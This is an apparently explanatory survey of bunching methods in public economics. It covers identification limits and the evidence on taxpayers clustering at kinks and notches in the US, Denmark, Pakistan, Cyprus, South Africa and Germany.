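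Blomquist and colleagues state the problem as one equation with two unknowns. The number of people who bunch depends on the elasticity and on how many people would otherwise have been in the interval, but the data show only the number who bunch. They prove that for any income distribution with some people at a kink, and for any elasticity above zero, there is a distribution of abilities that would produce exactly those incomes. That distribution can be as smooth at its edges as the observed incomes are on either side of the kink. In their example, which is modelled on Saez's data, people keep all of an extra dollar below the threshold and 84 cents above it, and elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 can all produce the same income distribution.

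A smaller kink does not help, because the interval shrinks but remains unobserved. Existing estimators give a single answer only because researchers assume a shape for the distribution within the interval. Saez used a straight line, and Chetty and colleagues used a polynomial.

The number of people in the pile at a notch is just as uninformative, but in principle notches offer a second measurement. The isoelastic model predicts an empty stretch above the notch, and its length depends on the elasticity. Bertanha and colleagues show that this is enough to identify the elasticity without restricting the shape of the ability distribution. Blomquist and colleagues caution that the result depends crucially on the isoelastic formula. Real data may also lack a clear empty stretch to measure, as at the Pakistani notches.

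### Replacing a single estimate with a range

In the critique, the density inside the interval can take any shape. Researchers who are willing to rule out the more extreme shapes can at least narrow the range of possible elasticities.

Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the density can rise or fall. Suppose the density in the example is 100 people per unit at both ends of the interval and can change by at most 20 per unit of income. The interval is longest if the density dips in the middle and shortest if it peaks there. To contain 200 people, the interval must be between 1.8 and 2.3 units long, so the elasticity lies between 0.07 and 0.09. If the density can change by 50 per unit, the upper end of the elasticity range rises to 0.16. If it can change by more than 50, the range has no upper end, because the density could drop to zero and stay there for any distance. The lower end stays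 above zero in all these cases.

Bertanha and colleagues applied this to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to people on low earnings. For married self-employed people, Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.77, while the lower bound under a conservative limit on the slope was 0.48. Another of their methods, which uses information about each taxpayer to predict the distribution, gave 0.55. In a standard model of optimal taxation, 0.77 implies a top tax rate of 37%, and 0.48 implies 48%. For unmarried self-employed people, the estimates hardly depended on the method.

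Goff also drops the isoelastic formula. He aims to estimate the average difference between what the people who bunch would have earned under each of the two tax rates. If the density falls steadily above the threshold, as it often does among high earners, the people who bunch must have come from at least as far away as a flat density would imply. In the example, that makes 0.08 a minimum. To get an upper bound too, Goff assumes bi-log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of the share of people below each income and the logarithm of the share above it are both concave. This limits how abruptly the density can change.

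Researchers can partly test with data whether real distributions satisfy the condition. Goff collected 27 published bunching papers, two thirds of which included a comparison distribution, such as incomes before the threshold existed. The condition usually held in these distributions. It failed in a substantial minority of papers, but often only slightly, and mainly where the quantity was not money. A researcher still has to assume that the comparison distribution resembles the hidden part of the one under study, but this is weaker than assuming a particular polynomial and easier for other researchers to debate.

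### Using more than one tax schedule

A more direct remedy is to observe the same people under different rules. In a working paper, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) showed that variation in tax schedules can identify the elasticity without restricting the distribution of preferences, as long as that distribution is the same under each schedule.

Suppose the rate above 100 was only 20% in an earlier year. Fewer people would have stopped at the threshold, and some of those who later stopped there would have been above it. If there is a thin stretch between 100 and 104 and the elasticity is 0.16, there would be only about 50 people per unit between 100 and 102 in that earlier year. If the elasticity is 0.08, there would be about 100.

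But preferences, wages and the wider economy can change between years. Marx also points out that this year's income often depends on last year's, which is a problem for notches as well as kinks. Suppose an employer offers everyone a 3% raise each year, and some workers turn it down to stay below an income limit. Their next raise then starts from a lower income. If the limit stays in place, more and more workers gather below it, leaving fewer above it for the researcher to use in fitting the curve. More than half of the 73 papers Marx surveyed concern thresholds that stay at the same level from year to year.

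Marx's solution is to follow individuals over time. For example, one group may have incomes 5% below the notch and another 10% below it. The notch then distorts growth rates of around 5% in the first group and around 10% in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have similar growth rates, each can be used to estimate how common the other's distorted growth rates would have been without the notch. In simulations with US household incomes, the usual estimates were biased, while those from this design were close to the true values.

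### When very few people bunch

Estimating an elasticity from a very small kink is hard even when the shape of the counterfactual distribution is known, because few people bunch there. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) examines how the usual confidence interval performs in this case. When nobody in the sample is at the threshold, the estimated elasticity is zero and the interval shrinks to that single point, even though the true elasticity is positive. If the expected number of bunchers is one, this happens about 37% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true elasticity at most about 63% of the time.

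A larger kink draws more people but also makes the hidden interval longer, which leaves more room for disagreement about the density's shape there. Huang offers wider intervals that allow for both problems, if the researcher can say in advance how smooth the density is. He tested them only on simulated data. Song's method also widens its margin of error to allow for a curve that may be slightly wrong.

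Other recent work uses bunching to separate the effect of a behavior from other differences between people. In *Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design*, Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied smoking during pregnancy, using data in which 81% of the women smoked no cigarettes. Differences in birth weight among these women's babies must have causes other than smoking. The researchers used those differences to separate the effect of smoking from that of other differences between smokers and nonsmokers. They estimated that the first daily cigarette reduces birth weight by about 8 grams. Their method doesn't require a model of why people are at zero, and it doesn't estimate how strongly they would respond to an incentive.

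### Piles with other causes

Bunching at a threshold may have nothing to do with the threshold. Caetano and colleagues list social norms, the 40-hour week and multiples of 5 or 10 among the ordinary sources of bunching. Lawmakers also tend to choose round numbers, so many thresholds lie where people would bunch anyway.

Dube, Manning and Naidu (2018) found clusters of this kind in administrative records of hourly wages, where rounding by survey respondents could not explain them. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, they attribute the clusters to employers who don't set wages exactly at the most profitable level.

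In Kleven and Waseem's data, almost 60% of self-employed taxpayers reported an income in even thousands of rupees. Some had probably multiplied a monthly figure by 12, so 240,000 was more popular than 230,000, which is round only as an annual figure. To account for this rounding, Kleven and Waseem separately analysed people who did not report even thousands. For the full population, they estimated how large a spike each kind of round number usually produces where no notch exists, and added a spike of that size to the counterfactual distribution at each notch. This second method needs similar round numbers nearby that are not notches. At the bottom of the income scale, all the most popular round numbers were notches, so they left that part of the full population out.

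Several rules can also share a threshold. In Pakistan, wage earners with incomes below 500,000 rupees did not have to file a tax return if they met certain other conditions. A pile just below 500,000 might therefore come from people avoiding paperwork, and attributing the whole pile to the tax rate would then overestimate the elasticity. Fitting a better curve doesn't help, because the curve shows only how many extra people there are, not why they are there.

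Researchers can test for these other causes by looking where the rule does not apply. Pakistan taxes wage earners and the self-employed on separate schedules, so bunching caused by a notch in one schedule should not appear in the other group unless that group's schedule has a notch at the same income. Vehicles exempt from a fuel-economy tax offer a similar comparison for carmakers. But the comparison group must have the same other reasons to bunch at the threshold. Wage earners would be a poor comparison for testing whether rounding explains bunching among the self-employed, because employers report wages to the tax authority and wage earners round much less.

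Observing one group before and after a change avoids that problem. Pakistan reformed the schedule for wage earners in 2008, and when a notch disappeared, so did the pile below it and the missing mass above it. If round numbers had caused the pile, it would have stayed. A pile that remains after a rule has gone is harder to interpret, because it could come from another cause or from people who have not yet adjusted.

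### What a pile can still establish

The dispute about elasticities matters less for the claim that maximizers end up at limits than it does for tax policy. Blomquist and colleagues agree that if abilities are distributed smoothly, a group of people exactly at a kink means the elasticity is above zero. Goff likewise calls bunching compelling evidence of some response, provided the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. Every row of the table above has the same 200 extra people at the threshold.

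A researcher can count those people more reliably when the pile is sharp. In the example, the fullest bin holds 260 people, while nearby bins outside the window hold about 100. Few smooth distributions would more than double in density and then fall back within a few units of income, exactly where the tax rate changes. An excess of 200 people spread over 20 bins would add only 10 to each, and a slightly different polynomial could remove it from the estimate. The most convincing cases are narrow piles that appear when the rule takes effect and disappear when it is removed.

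We can't infer from a pile how far past the threshold people would have gone. In the example, they might have earned up to 102 or up to 104. We also can't infer how much the pile would grow under a stronger incentive. Suppose the government raised the tax rate on earnings above 100 from 30% to 50%. The pile would grow from 200 to about 470 people with an elasticity of 0.08, but to about 740 with an elasticity of 0.16 and fewer people at each earnings level just above the threshold.

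## How many taxpayers stop at tax thresholds

Researchers have found taxpayers bunching at tax thresholds in several countries, sometimes too sharply to be an accident of the income distribution. Bunching is large among people who report their own income, and small or absent among people whose employers report it. Even where bunching is largest, most people who would gain by moving to the threshold do not move.

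### The US income tax

In the published version of his study of US tax returns (2010), Saez found bunching at only two kinks. One is the income at which people start to owe income tax, and the other is the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, where only the self-employed bunched.

The lack of bunching at some kinks is hard to reconcile with the simple model. Where income tax began, the rate rose from 0 to 15%, so a person kept 85 cents of the next dollar instead of the full dollar. At the rise from 15% to 28% that Saez simulated, the amount kept falls from 85 cents to 72. Both are cuts of about 15%, so in the isoelastic model, people with the same elasticity should reduce their income to either threshold from up to about the same percentage above it. Yet in his 1999 working paper, Saez found clear bunching only where tax began, and weak evidence or none elsewhere. He concluded that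 the elasticity was small for everyone except low earners.

The bunching at the credit's first kink probably reflects what people reported, not how much they worked. The credit grows with earnings up to that kink and then stays level for a while. Suppose it grows by 40 cents per dollar earned, and other taxes take 15 cents of every dollar. A self-employed person who earned less than the kink gains 25 cents for each dollar of income she invents, until her reported income reaches the kink. One who earned more saves 15 cents for each dollar she leaves out, until her reported income falls to the kink. Both do best by reporting income exactly at the kink, which they can do without changing how much they work.

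A wage earner faces the same credit, but her employer reports her pay to the tax authority, so she would have to change her hours or her job to reach the kink. Wage earners did not bunch there, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern.

This comparison doesn't prove that the self-employed were misreporting, because they can also choose their hours more freely than most employees. Chetty and colleagues cite studies that found larger responses among stadium vendors, bicycle messengers and taxi drivers, who can also choose their hours. But it is much harder to earn a precise amount over a year than to report one. In Saez's working paper, taxpayers who itemize, listing each deduction instead of taking a standard amount, bunched more than those who don't. This is another hint that reporting plays a role, because one more deduction lowers taxable income without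 any change in work.

### Larger kinks in Denmark and Sweden

Chetty and colleagues had records for the whole Danish population from 1994 to 2001, which linked each worker to an employer. In 2000 the marginal tax rate started at about 45% and reached about 63% above 267,600 kroner, or roughly $45,000. About a quarter of wage earners paid the top rate, so many people had incomes near this threshold. The share of an extra krone that a person kept fell by about 30% at the top threshold, compared with 11% at the start of the middle bracket, at 164,300 kroner.

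Wage earners clearly bunched at the top tax threshold. They bunched only a little at thresholds that cut the share of additional earnings they kept by about 10%, and not at all where the cut was smaller. Their earnings also did not change when small tax reforms altered that share by less than 10%.

The estimated elasticity rose with the size of the kink and was several times higher at the largest kinks than at the smaller ones, although in the isoelastic model it should be the same at both. Chetty and colleagues show that, without friction, one large kink should gather exactly as many people as two smaller kinks that together span the same rise in the rate, whatever formula describes the cost of effort. If changing jobs takes some trouble, the large kink gathers more, because more people find the gain worth the trouble. Their tests suggested that the higher estimates came from the size of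 the tax change, not from differences between people at different incomes.

Even so, all the elasticity estimates for wage earners were below 0.02. At an elasticity of 0.02, a 30% cut in the share of extra income people keep moves them to the threshold from at most 0.7% above it, or about 1,900 kroner ($320) a year. A pile can therefore be obvious in a graph even if nobody in it has given up more than a few hundred dollars of income. Chetty and colleagues suspect that the elasticity would be about ten times larger without friction, in which case people from up to 7.4% above the threshold would have moved to it.

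The Danish self-employed bunched sharply at small kinks as well as large ones, which fits the idea that they face less friction.

Bastani and Selin (2014), in *Bunching and Non-Bunching at Kink Points of the Swedish Tax Schedule*, found little or no bunching among Swedish wage earners at a large kink. Given the Danish results, these employees may care about tax but rarely adjust their earnings.

### People in the pile who had no reason to be there

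About 60% of Danish wage earners had no deductions, so they entered the top tax bracket when their wages passed the official threshold. Workers with large deductions entered it at higher wages, but their wages also bunched at the official threshold, even though their own tax rate did not change there.

Chetty and colleagues attribute this to how Danes negotiate pay. Unions and employers' associations agree wages for whole occupations, and the most common wage in an occupation was unusually likely to lie near the official threshold. Employers offered jobs that suited the majority, and some workers with different tax positions took them too.

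To find workers who had adjusted their wages individually, Chetty and colleagues used a cap on tax-deductible pension contributions, which averaged 33,000 kroner. About 3% of workers contributed up to the cap, so they entered the top bracket at wages 33,000 kroner above the official threshold. A second cluster of workers appeared at that wage. Workers with small deductions, who had no tax reason to stop there, did not cluster there, so another feature of that wage is unlikely to be the cause.

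The workers in the pension pile had looked for jobs that suited their own tax position. The main pile also includes workers whose unions and employers had in effect chosen for them, so counting everyone at the threshold overstates how many chose to be there.

### Notches in Pakistan

Pakistan's income tax had notches instead of kinks. The average rate on a person's whole income rose at thirteen thresholds for the self-employed and at twenty for wage earners. Kleven and Waseem circulated a study in 2012 that covered three years of returns. A later version, a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), covers all of the roughly four million personal income tax returns for 2006 to 2009.

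The people who filed these returns differed from most Pakistanis. Fewer than 2% of people of working age were registered for income tax, partly because the tax started above the 80th percentile of income and exempted farm income. More than 99% of filers were men, and about half were self-employed. They may also have been more honest than people who should have filed but did not.

Every notch studied had an excess of taxpayers below it and a shortfall above it. This table gives the main estimates from the later version, which exclude people who reported their income in round thousands.

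| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax for going one rupee past 500,000 | 12,500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Excess mass, as a multiple of the height of the counterfactual distribution | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share of people in the dominated region who did not move | 51% to 86% | about 90% |
| Fall in income that the notch would cause without friction | 5% to 15% | mostly 2% to 5% |
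| Elasticity without friction | mostly 0.05 to 0.15 | about 0.05 or less |

The elasticities for the self-employed are lower bounds. The upper bounds are mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, but many are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The notch at 200,000 rupees is an exception, with a lower bound of 0.30 and an upper bound above 1.

Wage earners faced smaller notches than the self-employed, so the kind of work they did is not the only reason the two groups bunched differently. But most of the difference disappears after adjusting for friction. The researchers estimate that without friction, bunching among wage earners would be about ten times as large.

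At the 700,000-rupee notch, clearly fewer wage earners reported incomes just above the threshold. Kleven and Waseem estimated that, without friction, the notch would draw people from as far as about 12,000 rupees above it. The dominated region alone was about 11,000 rupees wide, so the elasticity accounted for almost none of this response.

Some wage earners appear to have changed what they actually earned. Kleven and Waseem compared the distribution of taxable income, which includes self-declared income and deductions, with the distribution of employer-reported wages. Bunching in employer-reported wages was about two thirds as large as in taxable income. This isn't conclusive, because an employer could help a worker understate his pay. At the American credit, by contrast, wage earners did not bunch at all.

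### How many people stayed where they were

A self-employed Pakistani who earned 505,000 rupees had at least 7,500 rupees less after tax than if he had earned 500,000. Yet at every notch in the table, at least half of the people the researchers expected to find in the dominated region were still there.

The 2012 working paper and the later version both report that about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed as a group did not respond. The table's range is wider because it covers four notches individually. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), the published article, describes those who did not respond simply as a majority.

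At those four notches, a self-employed person who went just past the threshold lost 2.5% of his gross income. Most people just past the threshold stayed there, so whatever kept them must have outweighed that loss. The estimate doesn't depend on knowing the reasons, which the next section covers.

The estimate depends on the counterfactual distribution, but it does not seem very sensitive to exactly where the region ends. The share who stayed was almost the same in the lower half of the region as in the whole of it. Notches with similar incentives also gave similar results once the researchers corrected for friction. The observed piles differed greatly across the four notches, but the corrected piles were almost equal.

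Hardly anyone stayed in a dominated region for more than three years in a row. But others arrived each year, so the total share of taxpayers in these regions fell only slowly, while the share just below the notches grew. Four years of data were not enough to tell whether most people would eventually have moved.

The correction for friction accounts for people who did not respond, but not for those who moved much further than the threshold. Among the self-employed, the number of taxpayers dropped at each notch and then stayed roughly level until the next one. Waseem suggests that, at the higher notches, this may be because some people stopped filing and others moved from the middle of one bracket to the middle of another. Neither group would appear in the piles, so the estimated elasticities may be too low.

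The small elasticities are also surprising because tax enforcement in Pakistan is weak and audits are rare. But a person who already hides most of his income doesn't necessarily hide more when the rate rises. Bunching measures only how evasion responds to the tax rate, not how much evasion there is.

### Moving income into another category

Pakistan also had a notch based on type of income. If at least 50% of a person's total income came from self-employment, their entire income was taxed on the self-employed schedule. For people with both wages and self-employment income, the rate on that schedule was six percentage points higher on average. They could avoid the higher rate by relabeling some self-employment income as wages, or by doing more wage work and less self-employed work.

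Waseem plotted the share of income that came from self-employment and found a large excess of taxpayers below 50% and a large shortfall above it. The excess mass was 11.4 times the height of the counterfactual distribution, though the estimate was imprecise. The most responsive people cut their self-employment share by about 37 percentage points. Many went well below 50%, so not all of them were aiming for the threshold.

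Some people reported a share of exactly 50%, which put them in the higher-tax category. They may have tried to stop at the limit and misread where it was, because at every other notch in the Pakistani system the threshold itself belonged to the low-tax side. Or they may not have known how their income divided between the two kinds and entered the same figure for both. Waseem could not tell which explanation was right and left them out of the estimate.

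Taxpayers responded similarly to a later reform that did not involve a threshold in a measured quantity. In 2010 the government introduced a flat 25% tax on partnerships and kept graduated rates for sole proprietors. Within three years, the number of partnerships paying tax fell to 36% of its earlier level. The two forms are close substitutes for many small businesses, and about 55% of the owners of partnerships that disappeared then reported income as sole proprietors.

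### What happens when the rule changes

According to Kleven and Waseem, bunching among Pakistani wage earners disappeared when the 2008 reform removed their tax notches, except possibly for a very small amount at 500,000 rupees, where the exemption from filing a return still applied.

The reform replaced the notches with kinks at higher incomes. The marginal rate above the kinks was between 20% and 60%, but the bunching there was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slight excess was below the kinks instead of on both sides, perhaps because some people still took them for notches. Only the 2012 working paper contains this analysis, though Waseem's later version mentions that the earlier paper had used the reform to confirm the method.

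Companies provide better evidence that piles move with the rule. In another chapter, which Waseem wrote with Best, Brockmeyer, Kleven and Spinnewijn, the threshold is a ratio of profit to turnover. Pakistani companies owed either a tax on profits or a tax on turnover, whichever was larger. At rates of 35% on profits and 0.5% on turnover, the two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover. A company with a higher ratio can lower its tax by overstating its costs, but only until its reported profit falls to 1.43% of turnover. Below that, it owes the turnover tax, which doesn't depend on costs.

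The government used different rates for different companies and changed them over time:

| Companies | Tax on profits | Tax on turnover | Position of the kink (profits as a share of turnover) | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 35% | 0.5% | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| Reduced rate for small, newer companies, same years | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.00 |
| Standard rate, 2008 | 35% | none | no kink | 0.02 |
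| Standard rate, 2010 | 35% | 1% | 2.86% | 2.05 |

The excess mass is again a multiple of the height of the counterfactual distribution. In 2008, when the government had suspended the turnover tax, the excess mass at the old kink of 1.43% was no larger than the margin of error. When the turnover tax came back at 1%, excess mass formed at 2.86%.

The case for a reporting response is much stronger here than in the American data. A turnover tax of 0.5% gives a company very little reason to change how much it produces. If the pile at 1.43% came only from changes in production, the elasticity of output would have to be about 133, meaning that a 1% change in the share of turnover a company kept would change its output by 133%, which is implausible. The researchers conclude that most companies in the pile overstated their costs, and they estimate that the turnover tax reduced evasion by up to 60%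 to 70% of corporate income.

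## Why some people reach the threshold and others do not

Most Pakistani taxpayers just past a notch stayed there, so some friction must have kept them from moving, but the share who stayed does not show what that friction was. Other studies have tried to isolate particular causes, and some also describe people who gather at a threshold although they gain little or nothing by it. This behavior is harder to fit into the model than a failure to move.

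### Knowing where the threshold is

Many families know that the US Earned Income Tax Credit exists but not how it changes with income. In 2010, the credit for a parent of two reached a maximum of about $5,000, stayed there over a short range of income, and then shrank by 21 cents for each further dollar earned. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) cites interviews with 42 low-income families. Nine in ten had heard of the credit, but only two families knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it.

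Chetty, Friedman and Saez had the tax records of about 78 million people for 1996 to 2009, but no direct measure of what those people knew about the credit. They inferred it for each area from the share of credit claimants who reported some self-employment income and total earnings within $500 of the first kink, where the refund is largest. In 2008 this share was 2.4% nationally, 6.5% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. It was 6.6% in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas and 2.5% in Corpus Christi, 150 miles away. The national share almost tripled between 1996 and 2009.

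An area could have a lot of bunching because its residents know the schedule or because they are more willing to cheat. People who move between areas help separate these explanations. If knowledge is the cause, people who move to an area with more bunching should learn from their new neighbours, while people who move to an area with less should remember what they know. The researchers followed 21.9 million people who moved between 2000 and 2005. Among those who started in an area with a moderate amount of bunching, the share at the kink rose by 1.9 percentage points after a move to the top tenth of areas but fell by only 0.4 points after a move to the bottom tenth. Within a year, people who moved to the top tenth had closed about half of the gap between their old neighbours and their new ones.

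Refunds followed the same asymmetric pattern. A mover's refund rose by about $60 for each percentage point by which bunching was higher in the new area, but changed by a statistically insignificant $6 for each point by which it was lower. Differences in honesty or local jobs would not obviously affect only people who moved to areas with more bunching. States where random audits found more misreporting among people without the credit did not have more bunching, though the audits were not designed to be representative of individual states.

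Much of what the movers learned was probably how to report income. After auditors corrected a random sample of returns, less than half of the bunching at the first kink remained. This is stronger evidence of misreporting than the lack of bunching among wage earners.

Wage earners do not bunch in the same way, but Chetty and colleagues found that they respond too. In the tenth of areas with the most bunching among the self-employed, more wage earners had earnings in the range where the credit is largest, and their refunds were $122 higher on average than in the bottom tenth. Because these areas differ in many ways, Chetty and colleagues also looked at what happened when people had a first child, since the credit is tiny for people without children. Wages in the two kinds of area moved together until the birth, then became much more concentrated around the level that brings the largest refund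 in the areas with more bunching. A third child, which did not change the credit in those years, had no such effect.

Knowledge therefore moved wage earners closer to the earnings range that gives the largest credit, but not precisely enough to form a spike. The effect was modest, with changes in earnings raising total refunds nationwide by about 5%. Ignorance is also only part of the friction. Kostøl and Myhre, cited by Anagol and colleagues, found that workers' imperfect knowledge of a notch accounted for at least 30% of the friction in Norway, so other causes could account for a large share.

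### Paid help and the largest refund

Mortenson and Whitten (2020), in *Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits*, examined 258 million US tax returns from 1996 to 2014. The number of people bunching grew by 11% a year, from 134,300 to 866,600. They found bunching at seven kinks, nearly all of it at kinks that maximize a tax credit. About two thirds of bunchers were at the point where their refund was largest. Some taxpayers were at that point in consecutive years even though it had moved from one kink to another.

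The size of a kink does not explain this pattern. Mortenson and Whitten's *Online Appendix* lists the kinks that a single parent with two children faced in 2014. Her refund was largest at $16,333, where a kink in the Child Tax Credit cut the share she kept of the next dollar by 14%. The Earned Income Tax Credit had bigger kinks on either side, which cut that share by 27% at $13,650 and 23% at $17,830. In the isoelastic model, the bigger kinks should attract more people. But someone who can freely report any figure always gains by moving closer to the peak refund, so she has no reason to stop at any other kink.

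Bunching can be very common where the refund peaks. In 2003 the refund peaked for many parents at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit. Among single self-employed parents of one child who reported earnings within $1,500 of that kink, about 41% were there because of it. Other choices of window and polynomial gave estimates between 33% and 51%. A credit for college costs starts to shrink at $80,000 for a single parent, and with two students in the family the marginal rate rises by 50 percentage points. Nobody's refund peaks at that point, and Mortenson and Whitten found no bunching there for most groups in most years. They also found none at several smaller kinks for people with high incomes, although such people can easily afford advice.

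Better information, more paid help and tax software that recalculates the refund after each entry could all have contributed to the growth in bunching, but the number of people who bunch does not show how much each contributed. Over half of American filers pay someone to prepare their return, and Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025) note that there has been little evidence on how these preparers affect tax revenue.

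Most of the evidence linking preparers to bunching is correlational. In Chetty and colleagues' data, areas where the share of people using a preparer was 10 percentage points higher had about one percentage point more of their claimants at the kink, a large difference given the national average of 2.4%. But people who filled in their own returns also bunched more in those areas. Preparers may spread knowledge that then passes between neighbours, or firms may open offices where refunds are already high. Google searches containing the word "tax" were also more common in areas with more bunching, though the link was weaker. The best single predictor was the number of credit claimants per square mile, which explained 60% of the variation between areas.

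*Teaching the Tax Code* (Chetty and Saez, 2009) describes an experiment with 43,000 clients of the tax preparation company H&R Block who received the credit. Preparers gave half of them a simple, personal explanation of the schedule. In the sample as a whole, this had no significant effect on earnings the following year, although some groups seemed to respond differently from others. The movers, in contrast, had changed what they reported within a year. People may learn less from one explanation in an office than from living among others who already use the credit. The results may also differ because the experiment mainly measured earnings, whereas much of what the movers changed was probably just the income they reported.

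### The cost of changing

A person who knows exactly where the threshold is may still have to negotiate different hours or find another job to reach it. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold (2022), in *Bunching and Adjustment Costs*, followed a threshold in Cyprus from its creation to its removal. Until 2003, Cypriots paid no income tax on the first 9,000 pounds of taxable income and 20% on the next bracket. The government raised this threshold to 10,000 pounds in 2004 and to 10,750 in 2007 to keep up with rising earnings.

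In 2003 the distribution of wage earners' incomes was smooth around 10,000 pounds, so the later bunching there cannot be explained by 10,000 being a round number. Excess mass, measured as in the Pakistani studies, was 1.04 in the kink's first year, 1.16 in the second and 1.78 in the third. When the threshold moved in 2007, some people stayed at 10,000 pounds, and the bunching there took two years to disappear. Without friction, all of the bunching would have appeared in 2004 and disappeared in 2007.

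The gain from moving to a kink is small, so a modest obstacle is enough to prevent it, and staying put may be the sensible choice. In the isoelastic model with an elasticity of 0.25, a worker who would otherwise earn 10,100 Cypriot pounds gains the equivalent of about 18 pounds by coming down to 10,000. The largest gain, about 56 pounds, goes to a worker who would otherwise earn about 10,570.

Mavrokonstantis and Seibold estimate that wage earners faced an adjustment cost of 54 to 140 pounds (€93 to €238), or 0.5% to 1.5% of the income of the people affected. If everyone in the example faced a cost like that, almost nobody would move. In a version of their model that follows the reform year by year, each worker faces the cost only with some probability, which is as high as 67% in the first year and close to zero by the third.

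These estimates depend on where the bunchers came from. The usual model assumes that they moved down from higher incomes. But when the Cypriot threshold rose, a worker earning 9,500 pounds who had been paying 20% tax on his last 500 no longer paid any tax on them, which gave him a reason to earn more, up to the new threshold. Records that follow individuals suggest that some bunchers came from below. But people who later left the old kink tended to move further than they would have if they had come from below, which fits the usual model better.

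Under the usual model, leaving a kink cost €37 to €74, less than arriving, because an arriving worker needs a job that pays one particular amount, while a departing worker can take almost any other. Self-employed people faced much lower costs, €12 to €38, and had higher elasticities, 0.30 to 0.55 compared with 0.04 to 0.29 for wage earners. So the self-employed seem to bunch more both because they can move more easily and because they want to move further.

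### Few incomes to choose from

In the Cypriot model, a worker who pays the adjustment cost can choose any income she likes, whereas a person in the model of Anagol and colleagues has only scattered options. Their "lumpiness parameter" is the average distance between those options in money. If the options are $500 apart on average, the one nearest to a kink is typically about $250 away from it. The spread of the hump around a kink therefore shows how lumpy people's choices are, while its size still shows how strongly they respond.

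Ignoring this spread can distort the measurement, because bunchers who land outside the researcher's window raise the fitted curve. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the standard method underestimated the elasticity by as much as 50%. In some cases, its 95% confidence interval missed the true value in more than 90% of simulations. For small South African businesses, their own method gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks of the tax schedule, about twice the standard method's estimates.

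The parameter measures the size of the obstacle, not its cause. The difficulty of searching for a job, unpredictable wage negotiations and inattention can all leave a person with a few scattered incomes to choose from, so a careless taxpayer and one with an inflexible employer may look the same in the data.

South African firms with paid tax practitioners bunched more tightly than other firms, but the standard method could not distinguish the two groups' elasticities. This would be expected if practitioners help firms target the threshold more precisely without making them care more about tax. However, firms chose whether to hire practitioners, and better organized firms may be more likely both to hire one and to bunch tightly.

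### Taking a kink for a notch

At the lowest South African kink, where tax begins, the distributions for people and firms have the lopsided shape that a notch produces, although the tax owed does not jump there. The estimated elasticity for small businesses is also above 1 at this kink, far larger than at the higher ones.

Anagol and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people treat the kink as a notch. Having to make a payment may be a nuisance, in which case there is a real notch that the tax schedule does not show, and avoiding it is sensible. Or people may wrongly believe that crossing the threshold makes them owe tax on everything below it too. Firms with paid practitioners behaved less as if the kink were a notch, which fits both explanations, since a practitioner can handle the payment and correct the mistake.

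A US public pension rule provides a cleaner test. People who claim their pension before the normal retirement age and keep working lose one dollar of benefit for every two dollars they earn above an exempt amount, which was $17,640 in 2019. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 63-year-old with a pension of $1,000 a month who earns $23,640. She loses $3,000 that year, but once she reaches the normal retirement age her pension is about $16.50 a month higher, so she recovers the money over the following 15 years or so. On average, the adjustment roughly compensates people for the loss.

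Earning slightly more than the exempt amount can even leave a person better off. She loses very little now but still receives the later increase of about half a per cent of her pension for each month in which the rule reduced it. Many well-informed people should therefore stop just above the exempt amount. But in tax records covering all US residents with a Social Security number who were born from 1939 to 1954, nearly all of the bunching was just below it.

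Gelber and colleagues found more people bunched just below the exempt amount than just above it. This can happen because fewer people have higher incomes, but the pattern also appeared at ages when the distribution around the exempt amount was almost flat, and a simulation of people who understood the rule produced far less of it. Even people who had earned far more than the exempt amount before the rule applied to them mostly ended up below it, though they should have stopped just above it if they stopped at all.

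Their explanation is "spotlighting", which means applying the tax rate at one's current income to the whole of that income. A spotlighter would think that going past $17,640 costs half of everything she earns, or $8,820, when the first extra dollar really costs her 50 cents. She would see a large notch that does not exist. Some people who made this mistake and could not reduce their hours would stop working altogether, so the share in work would drop suddenly among people whose preferred earnings are just past the exempt amount. A kink would not cause such a drop. Gelber and colleagues found one, but it was small, which suggests that relatively few people both misread the rule and were unable to adjust.

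In the earlier example, the notch drew people with an elasticity of zero from further away than the kink drew people with an elasticity of 0.5. When people mistake a kink for a notch, the standard formula therefore counts their mistake as responsiveness. If this mistake is common at other kinks, many published elasticities are too high.

Some people mistakenly respond to their average rate instead of the rate on the next unit, as Ito (2014) found among electricity customers. The average rate rises only gradually past a kink, so these people have no reason to bunch there.

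### Piles that money does not explain

Seibold (2021), in *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior*, studied 8.6 million people who retired in Germany between 1992 and 2014. German workers can leave work at any age, but 29% of those who left their jobs from age 55 onwards did so in the month they reached a retirement age named in the pension rules. There are usually three such ages: the earliest at which a worker can claim a pension, the one at which she gets a "full" pension, and the "normal" one, after which her pension grows by 0.5% for each month she waits.

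The largest spikes in retirement are at ages 60, 63 and 65. For the average worker, the financial return to working longer falls by 22% at 60 and by 28% at 63, so stopping at those ages makes some sense. People also bunch at 65, although the return rises by 32% there and the standard model predicts a hole in the distribution at such a kink.

Seibold separated the effect of financial incentives from the effect of calling an age a retirement age, using 644 points at which German pension rules changed the reward for working. Some were official retirement ages, and others were purely financial, such as the point at which a worker has paid contributions for 35 years and qualifies for better terms. Measured as an elasticity, the response to official ages was on average seven times as large as the response to financial incentives alone. After he accounted for the effect of official ages, the elasticity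 for financial incentives was about 0.05.

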